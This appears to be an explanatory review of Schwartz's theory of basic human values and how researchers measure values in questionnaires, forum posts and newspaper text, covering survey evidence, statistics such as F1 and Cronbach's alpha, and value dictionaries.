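# Measuring the values expressed in text and online communities with Schwartz's theory of human values

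## Schwartz's values and what it means for a text to express one

The theory of basic human values, from cross-cultural psychology, describes what people treat as important in their lives. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992. He sorts values into ten types and arranges them in a circle, with types that are easy to pursue together side by side and types that conflict far apart. Psychologists measure the ten types with questionnaires, and the European Social Survey, a large recurring survey, has included one since its first round.

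Computer scientists have since used the theory to label arguments, news articles, political texts, and posts on Reddit and X. They started with word lists, later trained classifiers, and now also use large language models. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, lists several uses for such labels, including auditing the algorithms that rank social media feeds and aligning generative AI with chosen human values. But Schwartz built his theory to describe people, and a text has no priorities of its own, so anyone checking a score for "the values in a text" must first decide what that phrase means.

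### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are broader than attitudes. Obedience can matter at work, in school, in sport and among friends, whereas an opinion about Sunday trading concerns only that subject. People use their values as standards, judging a policy or a job offer by whether it helps or hinders what they care about. They also rank their values. Hardly anyone is against honesty or safety, so a person's values show mostly in which ones they will give up for others. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while sacrificing hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

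Schwartz derived the ten basic values from three kinds of needs that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need for people to coordinate with one another, and the need for groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, is a value because a group cannot last unless its members hold back impulses that would hurt the others. The right-hand column of the table lists the nineteen refined values that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*.

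| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; choosing, creating, exploring | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Achievement |
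| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| On the border of self-enhancement and conservation | (none) | Keeping up one's public image, avoiding humiliation | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of whatever would upset others or break social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
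| Conservation | Tradition | Commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| On the border of conservation and self-transcendence | (none) | Recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

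The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motivation. Achievement sits next to power because someone who seeks success is likely to gain authority on the way, and authority brings further success. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge in the original drawing because both subordinate the self to other people's expectations. These expectations come from parents, teachers or bosses in the case of conformity, and from custom and religion in the case of tradition.

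Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict in two ways. Openness to change opposes conservation, because independent thought and new experience are hard to combine with order, self-restraint and preserving the past. Self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence, because pursuing one's own success or dominance often requires neglecting other people's welfare. People differ widely in which side they favour, but Schwartz expects the same oppositions to organise everyone's priorities, and surveys in dozens of countries largely support this.

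Schwartz regards the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, which researchers can divide into four, ten or nineteen parts as their subject requires. To arrive at the nineteen, Schwartz and colleagues looked for basic values whose definitions had more than one component, then checked whether people's answers separated along the same lines. They separated face from power because questionnaire items about public image had fallen between power and security. They also separated humility from tradition because two of the items used to measure tradition were about being humble and accepting one's lot, which the definition of tradition does not mention.

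Dividing values more finely can change a study's conclusion. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who prized societal security tended strongly to see immigration as harmful, while personal security did not predict that view at all. A single security score would have hidden this difference. The distinction is harder to make in text, because sentences are rarely explicit about whose safety they concern. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of value detection in political texts, gives the example of a sentence on the duties of a national defence force. A search for the best-matching definition returned the correct value, societal security, along with its nearest competitor, personal security. When the search made errors, it generally confused neighbouring values on the circle and seldom retrieved unrelated material.

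### How the questionnaires turn answers into scores

The original instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), presents lists of abstract items such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents pick out the most and least important items, then rate every item as a guiding principle in their own lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to one's values) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (supremely important). It has more points at the upper end because people in trials placed most values somewhere between mildly and very important. As Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values*, the score for a value is the average rating of its items; hedonism has three items and universalism has eight.

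Children and people with little schooling find it hard to rate abstract values. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) therefore describes a person in a sentence or two, for instance a man who cares about being rich and owning expensive things. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The portraits describe what someone wants, which can differ from what he is like, since a man may value creativity without being creative. Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the SVS relies on people having articulated, abstract values they can report, while the PVQ requires only that they recognise their values in someone else.

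The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits for its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaces it from the 2025–26 round onwards. The new version has twenty portraits, nearly all one sentence long, and covers all nineteen refined values. Researchers cannot directly compare scores from the two versions, which makes it harder to compare recent writing with long-run survey data. The team added the word "now" to the instructions after Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked during testing whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they had become.

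Researchers usually adjust the raw answers before using them, because some people rate nearly everything as important and others rarely use the top of the scale. Suppose Ana's answers average 5.0 across all items and her tradition score is 5.2, while Ben's average 3.5 and his tradition score is 4.5. Ana looks more traditional on raw scores. Centring subtracts each person's own average, which leaves Ana at +0.2 and Ben at +1.0, so tradition stands out more among Ben's values than among Ana's. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends this correction to users of the European Social Survey's scale whenever they compare people's priorities or correlate values with other variables. A person's ten adjusted scores are their value profile.

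Researchers centre value scores because, if behaviour depends on trade-offs, a value's position relative to competing values should predict more than its absolute score. An experiment by Schwartz is consistent with this. Ninety people in Israel each decided how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 per cent chose the cooperative split. The figure was between 35 and 43 per cent for each of the other three combinations of high and low ratings, so people who rated benevolence high were much less likely to cooperate if they also rated power high.

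However, centring removes a person's average rating from the data. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that this average can be informative, because a person who rates everything low may really be less guided by values. Centring also changes results. In a meta-analysis they cite, power correlates with the personality trait agreeableness at −.57 when ratings are centred and at −.25 when they are raw. Part of this difference arises because centred scores have to balance around zero, so a high score on one value pushes others down. Centring suits questions about priorities, but the raw average is worth keeping alongside the centred scores.

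### Four meanings of "the values in a text"

Take an invented post on a forum for shopkeepers:

"My grandmother closed the shop every Sunday for fifty years, and everyone on the street respected her for it. I open on Sundays and don't feel guilty about it. Nobody should have to plan their week around a rule they never chose."

The post is plainly about tradition, and also about conformity and self-direction, but it has nothing to do with protecting nature. A text is relevant to a value if it is about that value, whether for or against it, so a shopkeeper's post defending Sunday closing would score just as high on relevance to tradition. A relevance score alone can therefore put opposite camps together. Believers and people who have left a religion both write about tradition a good deal, but a thesis on Reddit communities, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational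 Social Science* (2025), lists r/Quakers and r/Bible among those most favourable to tradition and r/exmuslim among those most hostile to it.

They differ in stance, the side a text takes on a value it concerns. The Sunday post is favourable to self-direction and unfavourable to tradition, or at least to being bound by it. Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, give each community one score for relevance and another for stance. Their method assigns r/migraine a negative stance towards hedonism. That seems right as a description of the writing, since people with migraine presumably warn each other about wine and late nights, but it probably doesn't mean that they care less about pleasure than other people do.

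Some labelling schemes combine relevance and stance. *EAVIT* (2025) reproduces the definitions used in ValueEval, a 2023 competition in detecting the values behind arguments. They begin "It is good to..." and continue with examples such as "arguments towards more creativity or imagination", so a label applies only if the argument favours the value. Annotators following these definitions would label the Sunday post with self-direction but not tradition, while annotators marking relevance would label it with both. Both groups would be following their instructions correctly, but a model trained on one set of labels would appear to make errors when tested on the other.

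Relevance and stance together make up a text's expressed values, which are the values it invokes or supports, regardless of who wrote it. The author's held values are separate, and the natural way to measure them is with a questionnaire. For example, a shopkeeper who took over her grandmother's shop might tick "very much like me" beside a portrait of someone who follows family traditions, but she may have written her post after a quarrel with the council about opening hours. *Taking a SEAT* (2025), a paper on predicting how individual readers interpret values in text, follows earlier work in treating values as belonging to people rather than objects. On that view, the post has no values of its own and is at most evidence of a person's values.

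Survey researchers often infer people's values from their opinions on current issues. Schwartz calls this practice hazardous because several values can lie behind one opinion. Someone who names free speech as a national priority probably cares about openness, but could also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. In most of the eleven samples he examined, people who wanted the public to have more say in government decisions tended to favour self-direction and universalism. In the Israeli data, however, the strongest support came from people who emphasised conformity, security and tradition, perhaps because the government of the day was pursuing policies that conservative groups detested. Schwartz's warning applies at least as strongly to forum posts, which are usually opinions on current issues, written in circumstances the researcher cannot see.

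The audience also affects which values a text expresses. The Sunday post addresses other shopkeepers, and its author might put things differently to her mother. *Value Faces* describes relationships as activating certain values, and so shaping which ones other people observe. Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately leave out the setting, and he accepts that a person's priorities in a particular setting may vary around her general ones. So someone's posts and her questionnaire can differ and both be accurate. Averaging over many posts should cancel some of the chance effects of topic and mood, but if all the posts come from one forum, it will not remove that forum's influence.

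The remaining option is to rely on readers, who may disagree. One person takes the Sunday post as an attack on tradition. Another notices the affection for the grandmother and finds respect for tradition in it, and a third, thinking of the seven-day week, sees ambition. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, define value expression as the extent to which a post "expresses attributes associated with a given value", and ask many people to judge it. In their example, a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, all the annotators found concern for equality and none found tradition. They split over humility, with some taking the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can know of other people.

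The researchers regard both readings of humility as valid and conclude that a single correct label may not exist. That seems right for much of what people post, but some of the disagreement could arise because readers define humility differently. Schwartz defines it as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Readers who apply the everyday meaning are reporting how the post strikes them, while those who apply Schwartz's definition are doing something closer to classification. A study of how a feed feels to its users needs the everyday readings, but Schwartz's definition is safer for a comparison with questionnaire scores because the questionnaire uses it too.

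### The statistics that studies of values in text report

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together). Among about 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, Schwartz reports a correlation of .33 between age and tradition, −.37 between age and stimulation, and −.09 between age and power. Older people tend to care more about tradition and less about novelty, while age is almost unrelated to their wish for power. Even a correlation of .33 leaves room for many exceptions, because a straight-line relation with age accounts for only about 11 per cent (.33 squared) of the variation in how much people value tradition.

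Rank correlation does the same with positions in place of scores, so it measures only how well two orderings agree. If one reader orders five values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another orders them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the usual version, Spearman's rank correlation, is .80. It suits rating scales, where the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 5 to 6. Epstein and colleagues use it to compare a model's ratings with a person's.

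With either kind, it matters which scores the researcher compared. Correlating tradition scores from text with tradition scores from questionnaires, across many authors, tests whether the method can tell traditional people from untraditional ones. Correlating the ten scores of one profile with the ten scores of another is a much easier test to pass. In Schwartz and colleagues' samples, caring for close others averaged 5.41 on the six-point scale and power over resources averaged 3.05. Most groups rank the two in that order, so two profiles can correlate highly even if they share nothing distinctive.

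For classifiers the usual figure is F1. Imagine 1,000 sentences of which 50 concern tradition. A classifier flags 60 sentences, and 30 of those flags are correct. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30 out of 60, or .50. Its recall, the share of tradition sentences it found, is 30 out of 50, or .60. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes weakness in either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × .50 × .60 ÷ 1.10 ≈ .55

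Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flags anything would label about 95 per cent of the sentences correctly, the same as this classifier. Studies of ten or nineteen values often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each value, so a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one.

Unlike F1, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off for flagging a sentence. For tradition, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sentence that concerns tradition a higher score than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing yields .5 and perfect ordering yields 1. If a value is rare, a classifier with a good AUC can still produce mostly false flags. For example, if a cut-off catches 40 of the 50 tradition sentences and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950, then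 95 of the 135 flags are false, even though the AUC may be close to .9.

"Correct" here means that the classifier matched a label from human annotators, so the meaning of its score depends on how well those annotators agreed. Raw percentages are misleading here too, because some agreement happens by chance. If two people each mark tradition in 10 of 100 posts and 4 of those posts are the same, they agree on 88 posts, counting the 84 that neither marked. But two people marking 10 posts each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance: (.88 − .82) ÷ (1 − .82), or about .33. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of annotators and to graded ratings, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what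 chance would produce. Low agreement may come from careless annotators, vague instructions or honest differences in reading, and neither measure shows which. Many datasets then label each post by majority vote, so a classifier that matches the majority is counted as fully correct even when four in ten annotators chose a different label.

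## Survey and word-rating evidence for the ten values

Schwartz derived his ten values by reasoning about what people and groups need, so he had to show that people in different societies distinguish them and that the values fall in the order he predicted. Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, reported the first large test, a survey of 56 value items in 20 countries. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, extended it to 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. Later studies, using new questionnaires and stricter statistics, have found good support for the broad oppositions between values but weaker support for the exact boundaries between the ten.

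### Drawing the circle from people's ratings

Researchers infer the circle of values from how respondents rate individual items. They start with the correlation between every pair of items, which for 56 items means 1,540 correlations. People who rate "an exciting life" highly also tend to rate "a varied life" highly, while people who rate "detachment" highly tend not to. Multidimensional scaling then maps the items as points on a flat surface, shifting them until items with high correlations lie close together and items with low or negative correlations lie far apart.

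Schwartz's theory predicts that the items for each value will occupy a wedge of the map, and that the wedges will follow the order of the value circle. Schwartz drew the boundaries himself under a set of rules. A region counted as evidence for a value if he had assigned at least 70 per cent of its items to that value in advance. When he averaged the first 36 samples, all ten values had their own regions. However, tradition lay outside conformity instead of beside it, so he changed the theory to put the two in a single wedge.

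The values separated less cleanly in individual samples. All ten had their own regions in 29 per cent of the 97 samples. In another 39 per cent, eight had their own regions and the other two shared one. Values that shared a region were mostly neighbours on the circle. In 84 per cent of samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour.

To check the order of the values, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn each sample's circle into the predicted one. For example, if hedonism lies between stimulation and self-direction, one swap corrects the order. Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample needed fewer than seven, which would rarely be enough to correct a random order. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the opposition between self-enhancement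 and self-transcendence in 94.

Schwartz had some evidence that finding ten values was not just a result of writing the survey to cover ten. He had included items for an eleventh value, spirituality, but dropped it because they formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples, even after he relaxed his criterion. In 19 samples, local researchers added values they thought the survey had missed. Nearly all of these fell in a suitable existing region, such as "chastity" in tradition and "clever" in achievement. The exception was four items about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. He concluded that no major kind of value seemed to be missing, but that the evidence could not settle the matter.

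The maps also depend heavily on judgement. The boundaries may bend, and different programs or settings can produce different maps from the same answers. An earlier analysis of German data from the European Social Survey had found several departures from the ideal circle. Bilsky and Janik (2008), in *The structural organization of human values*, reanalysed the German data from three rounds of the survey and found a perfect match in each. They had started every item at its predicted position and let the program adjust it from there. They argued that several maps may fit about equally well and that the one closest to the theory is the most informative. Their result shows that the answers are compatible with the circle, which is weaker evidence than finding the circle without starting from it. But the starting position may not matter much. In their 2012 study of nineteen values, Schwartz and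 colleagues also started from the predicted circle, and they got very similar results when they repeated the analysis from a position computed from the data.

### Testing whether the values are separate

In *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* (2004), Schwartz and Boehnke described their work as the first statistical test of the theory, since earlier support had come from judging plots by eye. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items measure which value. The model treats each answer as due partly to an underlying value and partly to something specific to the item. The link between an item and its value is called a loading.

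If two items with loadings of .7 and .6 measure the same value, the model predicts that they correlate at .7 × .6 = .42. If they measure two different values that correlate at .5, it predicts .7 × .6 × .5 = .21. The software estimates the loadings and the correlations between values that best reproduce the data, then reports how much is left unexplained. If two values correlate at nearly 1, the questionnaire has not separated them. This model tests only whether the values are distinct. To test the circle as well, the researcher has to require that correlations between values fall as their distance around the circle grows, as Schwartz and Boehnke did.

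Researchers commonly use three measures of model fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and researchers usually want at least .90. RMSEA and SRMR measure the remaining error, so lower is better, with typical limits between .06 and .08. These cutoffs are conventions, and a model can pass on one measure and fail on another.

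The 2012 study tested the nineteen refined values on 6,059 people in ten countries, using 57 new portraits, three for each value. On the six-point answer scale, the first model had a CFI of .869. The researchers dropped nine items and moved one about loyalty from dependability to caring, which raised the CFI to .915, with an RMSEA of .040 and an SRMR of .036. No two of the nineteen values correlated above .80. But when they grouped the nineteen back into the original ten, the CFI was .886, below their own threshold. They kept the ten-value model because its RMSEA and SRMR were acceptable and CFI tends to fall in models with many variables. That defence is reasonable, but they chose items after seeing the data, so the .915 is weaker evidence of fit than it appears, and the obvious next step was to test the model on a new sample.

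Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. They fitted a separate model for each of the four higher-order values, because items from opposite sides of the circle affect one another in ways irrelevant to whether neighbouring values are distinct. The self-transcendence model fitted in nearly every group. The models for openness to change and conservation fitted in more than four-fifths of groups on every measure of fit. The self-enhancement model met the RMSEA limit in only 22 of the 49 groups, and it fitted in all of them only after they adjusted it group by group.

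Schwartz and Cieciuch's 2022 maps reproduced the order of all nineteen values without a reversal, but that order had changed since 2012. The earlier theory placed universalism next to self-direction and benevolence nearer to conservation. Universalism and benevolence had swapped places in all fifteen of the 2012 samples, and also among the 10,439 Poles studied in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (Cieciuch and Schwartz, 2012). The circle tested in 2022 has benevolence next to self-direction, so the result supports the corrected order. Researchers who check text against the Schwartz order need to say which version they mean.

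### Neighbouring values and short scales

The most common complaint about the questionnaires is that they fail to separate adjacent values. The 21-portrait version, which the European Social Survey used for two decades, has two items per value, except for universalism, which has three. *Bringing Values Back In*, a 2008 study of national samples from 20 countries, tested that version and could distinguish only seven values after merging some adjacent pairs. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz attribute this problem to a conflict between covering all of a broad value and choosing similar items.

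Schwartz replies that the values form a continuum, so neighbours should blend. This is consistent with the theory, but it means that separate and merged neighbours both count in its favour. The theory's predictions about which values oppose each other across the circle are easier to refute, and they have held up much better. A practical reply is that values can correlate with each other and still relate differently to other variables. In an Italian sample from the 2012 study, age correlated at .26 with concern for nature and at −.13 with tolerance, both of which belong to universalism. In an earlier Italian sample, whose questionnaire gave a single universalism score, age correlated with that score at only .09.

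Low reliability is the other long-standing complaint. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing. With k items whose average correlation with one another is r, the standardised version is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between items (r) is .30, two items give an alpha of .46, three give .56 and eight give .77. A short scale therefore has a lower alpha than a long one even when its items are just as good. Schwartz also chose varied items to cover the whole of each value, which lowers alpha further. Two nearly identical questions would have raised alpha but covered less of the value.

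The averages below, which Schwartz and Cieciuch compiled for the ten basic values, come from different sets of samples, so small differences mean little.

| Questionnaire | Items | Samples | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised PVQ | 57 | 49 | .76 |
| PVQ, 40-item version | 40 | 57 | .64 |
| Schwartz Value Survey | 56 or 57 | 94 | .61 |
| European Social Survey version | 21 | 34 | .57 |

On the revised questionnaire, reliability averages .84 for the four higher-order values and .70 for the nineteen refined values. Humility has the lowest average, .47, and exceeded .60 in only four of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that a short set of similar questions may be unable to capture humility, because it can come from concern for others or from deference to social expectations. Humility did appear where the theory places it, between self-transcendence and conservation.

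Random error in a questionnaire limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with it, to the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. If alpha is taken as the reliability, a perfect measure of someone's values would correlate at only about .75 with scores from the European Social Survey version, and at about .69 with the revised questionnaire's humility score. A modest correlation between text and questionnaire scores is therefore partly due to error in the questionnaire.

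### Places where the circle fits less well

In the 1994 data, the match was better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Strack and Dobewall took up a similar conclusion, drawn from the European Social Survey, that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". In the 49-group study, the maps for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from the common pattern on one of the two dimensions. The self-enhancement model fit worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel. Across groups, its CFI correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that where life is insecure, pursuing one's own interests is more necessary and more acceptable, so fine distinctions between success, wealth and dominance matter less.

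Some of the deviation is probably noise. In the 1994 study, one sample of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 swaps to match the ideal order and another, from Hebei, needed six, so a country's fit can depend heavily on who took part. With the revised questionnaire, China fits the common map on both dimensions. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also recovered the nineteen values and the four higher-order ones from 9,590 people aged 11 to 60.

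The samples are a weakness throughout. The early studies sampled mostly teachers and students. For the 2012 study, the Finnish researchers sent questionnaires home with schoolchildren for their parents, while the Turkish researchers approached students in cafeterias. Most of the 49 groups in the 2022 study were also convenience samples. Schwartz argues that agreement between samples is more impressive when they are so mixed. This is a reasonable argument about the structure of values, but such samples don't show what a nation cares about. The European Social Survey draws representative samples, but it has used the least reliable of the four questionnaires.

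Individual items can also change their meaning between countries. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, a study of 88 samples from 40 countries, found that about 16 per cent of items in an average sample did not group with the value they were expected to measure. "Social power" grouped with power in all 97 of the 1994 samples, but "healthy" grouped with security in only 57 per cent. Researchers who compare countries therefore do better to use only items that measure the same value in each one.

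To check for such changes more formally, researchers test measurement invariance, which has three levels. At the configural level, the same items go with the same values in every group. At the metric level, they do so equally strongly, so researchers can compare how values relate to age or voting across groups. At the scalar level, people who hold a value equally strongly also give the same answers on average, whatever their group. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare group averages, for example to say that Greeks value tradition more than Swedes. In the 49-group study, three of the four higher-order values reached the metric level, and self-enhancement nearly did after adjustments. None reached the scalar level.

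Even perfect invariance would not show what people have in mind when they answer. Two respondents may both say that family security matters a great deal to them, one thinking of life insurance and the other of living with her parents. This fits Schwartz's theory, because he defines values by their goals and expects people to pursue the same goal in different ways. The questionnaires avoid the problem by staying abstract. Ordinary writing is full of such concrete details, so a method that learns how people write about security in one culture may miss it in another.

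### Starting from the dictionary

Other researchers have started with a language's words for values and looked for groups among them. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of these studies. Aavik and Allik (2002) reduced 560 value words from an Estonian dictionary to 78 and asked 294 Estonians how important each one was to them. Factor analysis, used without choosing the groups beforehand, produced six: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. Together these accounted for 45.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The same people filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, and correlations between the two sets of scales ranged from .20 to .50.

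De Raad and colleagues (2016) started with roughly 500 to 640 value terms per language and looked for groups of terms common to Spanish, Dutch and Austrian German. They settled on five groups: interpersonal relatedness, status and respect, commitment and tradition, competence, and autonomy. Their participants did not complete a Schwartz questionnaire, so these groups can be compared with his values only by their content.

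Christen and colleagues (2016) departed furthest from Schwartz's theory. They collected 448 value words from psychology and philosophy and expanded each into a bag of synonyms, ending with 3,749 English and 4,775 German terms. They sorted the bags using automatic classification and expert judgement, and mapped the distances between them. The map resembled no existing theory of values, which the researchers took as evidence for value pluralism.

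Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that the results of such studies differ because each reflects the peculiarities of its own words and methods as well as the structure of values. They add that the findings broadly agree with Schwartz's four higher-order values, citing work by Borg and others and by Schwartz himself. The group labels in the first two studies are consistent with this. De Raad's relatedness, status, tradition and autonomy correspond fairly well to self-transcendence, self-enhancement, conservation and openness to change, though competence matches none of the four. Most of the Estonian groups are just as easy to match to a higher-order value.

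The match with Christen's map is harder to see, but that map is based on similarity of meaning between words, whereas Schwartz's circle shows which goals the same people tend to prize. "Wealth" and "authority" are not synonyms, yet both belong to power because people who care about one often care about the other. Christen's result is therefore only weak evidence against a theory of people's priorities. It suggests more strongly that the ten values may be hard to recover from similarities between words.

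The vocabulary studies weaken the case for exactly ten values. Researchers who began without Schwartz's list found five or six groups. Those numbers also depend partly on the method and the language, because factor analysis favours a few broad groups and a language with many words for courtesy will tend to produce a courtesy factor. If values form a continuum, as Schwartz says, ten is a convenient number of divisions, and strong claims are safer at the level of the four higher-order values.

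### Values of people and values of cultures

All of this evidence concerns differences between individuals. To compare whole societies, Schwartz developed a separate set of seven orientations, arranged as three contrasts. Embeddedness, in which people find meaning through their group and its shared way of life, contrasts with intellectual and affective autonomy. Hierarchy contrasts with egalitarianism, and mastery of the world contrasts with harmony with it. Schwartz derived the orientations by reasoning about problems that every society has to solve, then measured and tested them using national averages on items of the Schwartz Value Survey. Researchers have since used the orientations to study differences between countries in areas such as corporate governance and democratisation.

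The ten values would not work for comparing nations, because items can group differently when researchers average them by nation. Among individuals, "authority" belongs to power and "humble" to tradition, and someone who wants to command does not usually prize modesty. Among nations, the two items group together under hierarchy, because a society that accepts unequal ranks as legitimate tends to approve of both superiors who command and inferiors who defer.

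An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people in each of three countries rate authority and humility:

| Country | Ratings (authority, humility) | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| C | (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 3) | (4, 4) |

Within each country the correlation is −1, because people who rate authority higher rate humility lower. Between the country averages it is +1, and across all nine people, ignoring country, it is 0. All three figures are correct, but they measure different relationships, and the correlation within countries doesn't determine the correlation between country averages. This is why the 2012 study removed the differences between countries before testing the circle on its combined samples.

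An online forum's average score is a group average of the same kind. Forums that score high on tradition may also score high on stimulation, even if hardly any of their members prize both. Schwartz's theory is about individuals, so forum averages that don't form the circle would not refute it. The scores could also be inaccurate for individual members even if the averages did form the circle.

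## Counting value words and comparing the counts with authors' questionnaires

The simplest automatic way to measure values in text is to list words for each value and count how often they occur. The method needs few resources, it works on the writing of people who have died or can't be contacted, and anyone can check which words produced a score. It assumes that people refer more often to the things they value. Researchers can test this by comparing the word counts from people's writing with the same people's questionnaire answers. In studies that have done so, the two agree weakly for most values and hardly at all for security.

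### Thirty words in a century of newspapers

Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, made a short lexicon with three nouns for each of Schwartz's ten values. The nouns for security are "security", "safety" and "protection", and those for hedonism are "luxury", "pleasure" and "delight". They took candidate words from the Schwartz Value Survey and a thesaurus, and avoided words with several common meanings, such as "practice", which can mean a custom or a professional's office. Some of the words they kept are still ambiguous alone, so they counted a value as present on a page only if all three of its words appeared there. For example, "respect" suggests tradition only alongside "tradition" and "custom".

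To check whether the words for each value belonged together, the researchers took pairs of words and divided the number of web pages containing both by the average number containing each word. "Kindness" and "mercy", both benevolence words, scored .09, while "kindness" and "strength" scored .03. Pairs from the same value averaged .09, and pairs from different values averaged .05. The words for achievement and tradition failed this check because they appeared with other values' words about as often as with each other.

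Bardi and colleagues then measured the share of American newspaper pages that mentioned each value in every year from 1900 to 2000. Mentions of security rose sharply at the start of the Second World War and fell at its end. They compared each value's yearly share with a behaviour that might express the value, such as alcohol consumption for hedonism, or the share of workers employed as police and guards for security. Values correlated with their matching behaviours at .56 on average, and with the other behaviours at .07.

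Two measures that both rise over a century will correlate even if they are unconnected. The number of films released per head was meant to reflect stimulation, and it correlated at .89 with stimulation words, but it also correlated at .82 with conformity words. Some of the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for year, with an average coefficient of .33 for matching pairs and .02 for the others.

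Bardi and colleagues also report that the values correlate with one another in newspapers much as they do in American students' questionnaires, with an agreement of .93. That figure is probably too high, because ten values form only 45 pairs but the comparison used 55 correlations. It seems to include each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. The results also describe a whole country year by year, so they don't show that a person who writes about safety cares about it more than other people do. Bardi and colleagues recommend testing individuals next.

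### Building a longer dictionary

Three words per value miss most of what people write. Ponizovskiy and colleagues therefore built the Personal Values Dictionary (PVD), starting with the English words from Christen's map of values, the 271 words used in the items of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts sorted the words into the ten values. They dropped a word if they agreed it was irrelevant to values or could not agree where it belonged, which left 2,570 words. Each word could count towards only one value, because a word shared by two values would have made their scores correlate automatically.

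The researchers next checked whether the words for each value occur together in real writing. They used half of the texts in four collections: American fiction, personal blogs, political blogs, and essays in which people described their values and recent activities. For each value they ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. They kept a word if, in at least two collections, it belonged at least loosely (a loading of .1 or more) to a group that made sense as part of the value. The final dictionary has 1,068 words, ranging from 85 for security to 140 for self-direction.

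The lists have very high internal consistency, .94 on average, but much of this comes from how many words they contain. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, a list of 107 words reaches .94 if the words correlate at only .13. Text length probably raises consistency too. The researchers recorded only whether each word occurred, and a long text is more likely to contain any given word, so words can correlate just because some texts are longer.

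Scores were only modestly stable over time. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, centred scores from the two years correlated at .32 on average. Tradition was the most stable at .63 and power the least at .16, so how much someone writes about power in one year is a poor guide to how much they will write about it in the next. Both main oppositions of the value circle appeared in all five collections that the researchers mapped, although in three of them self-enhancement lay closer to conservation than to openness to change.

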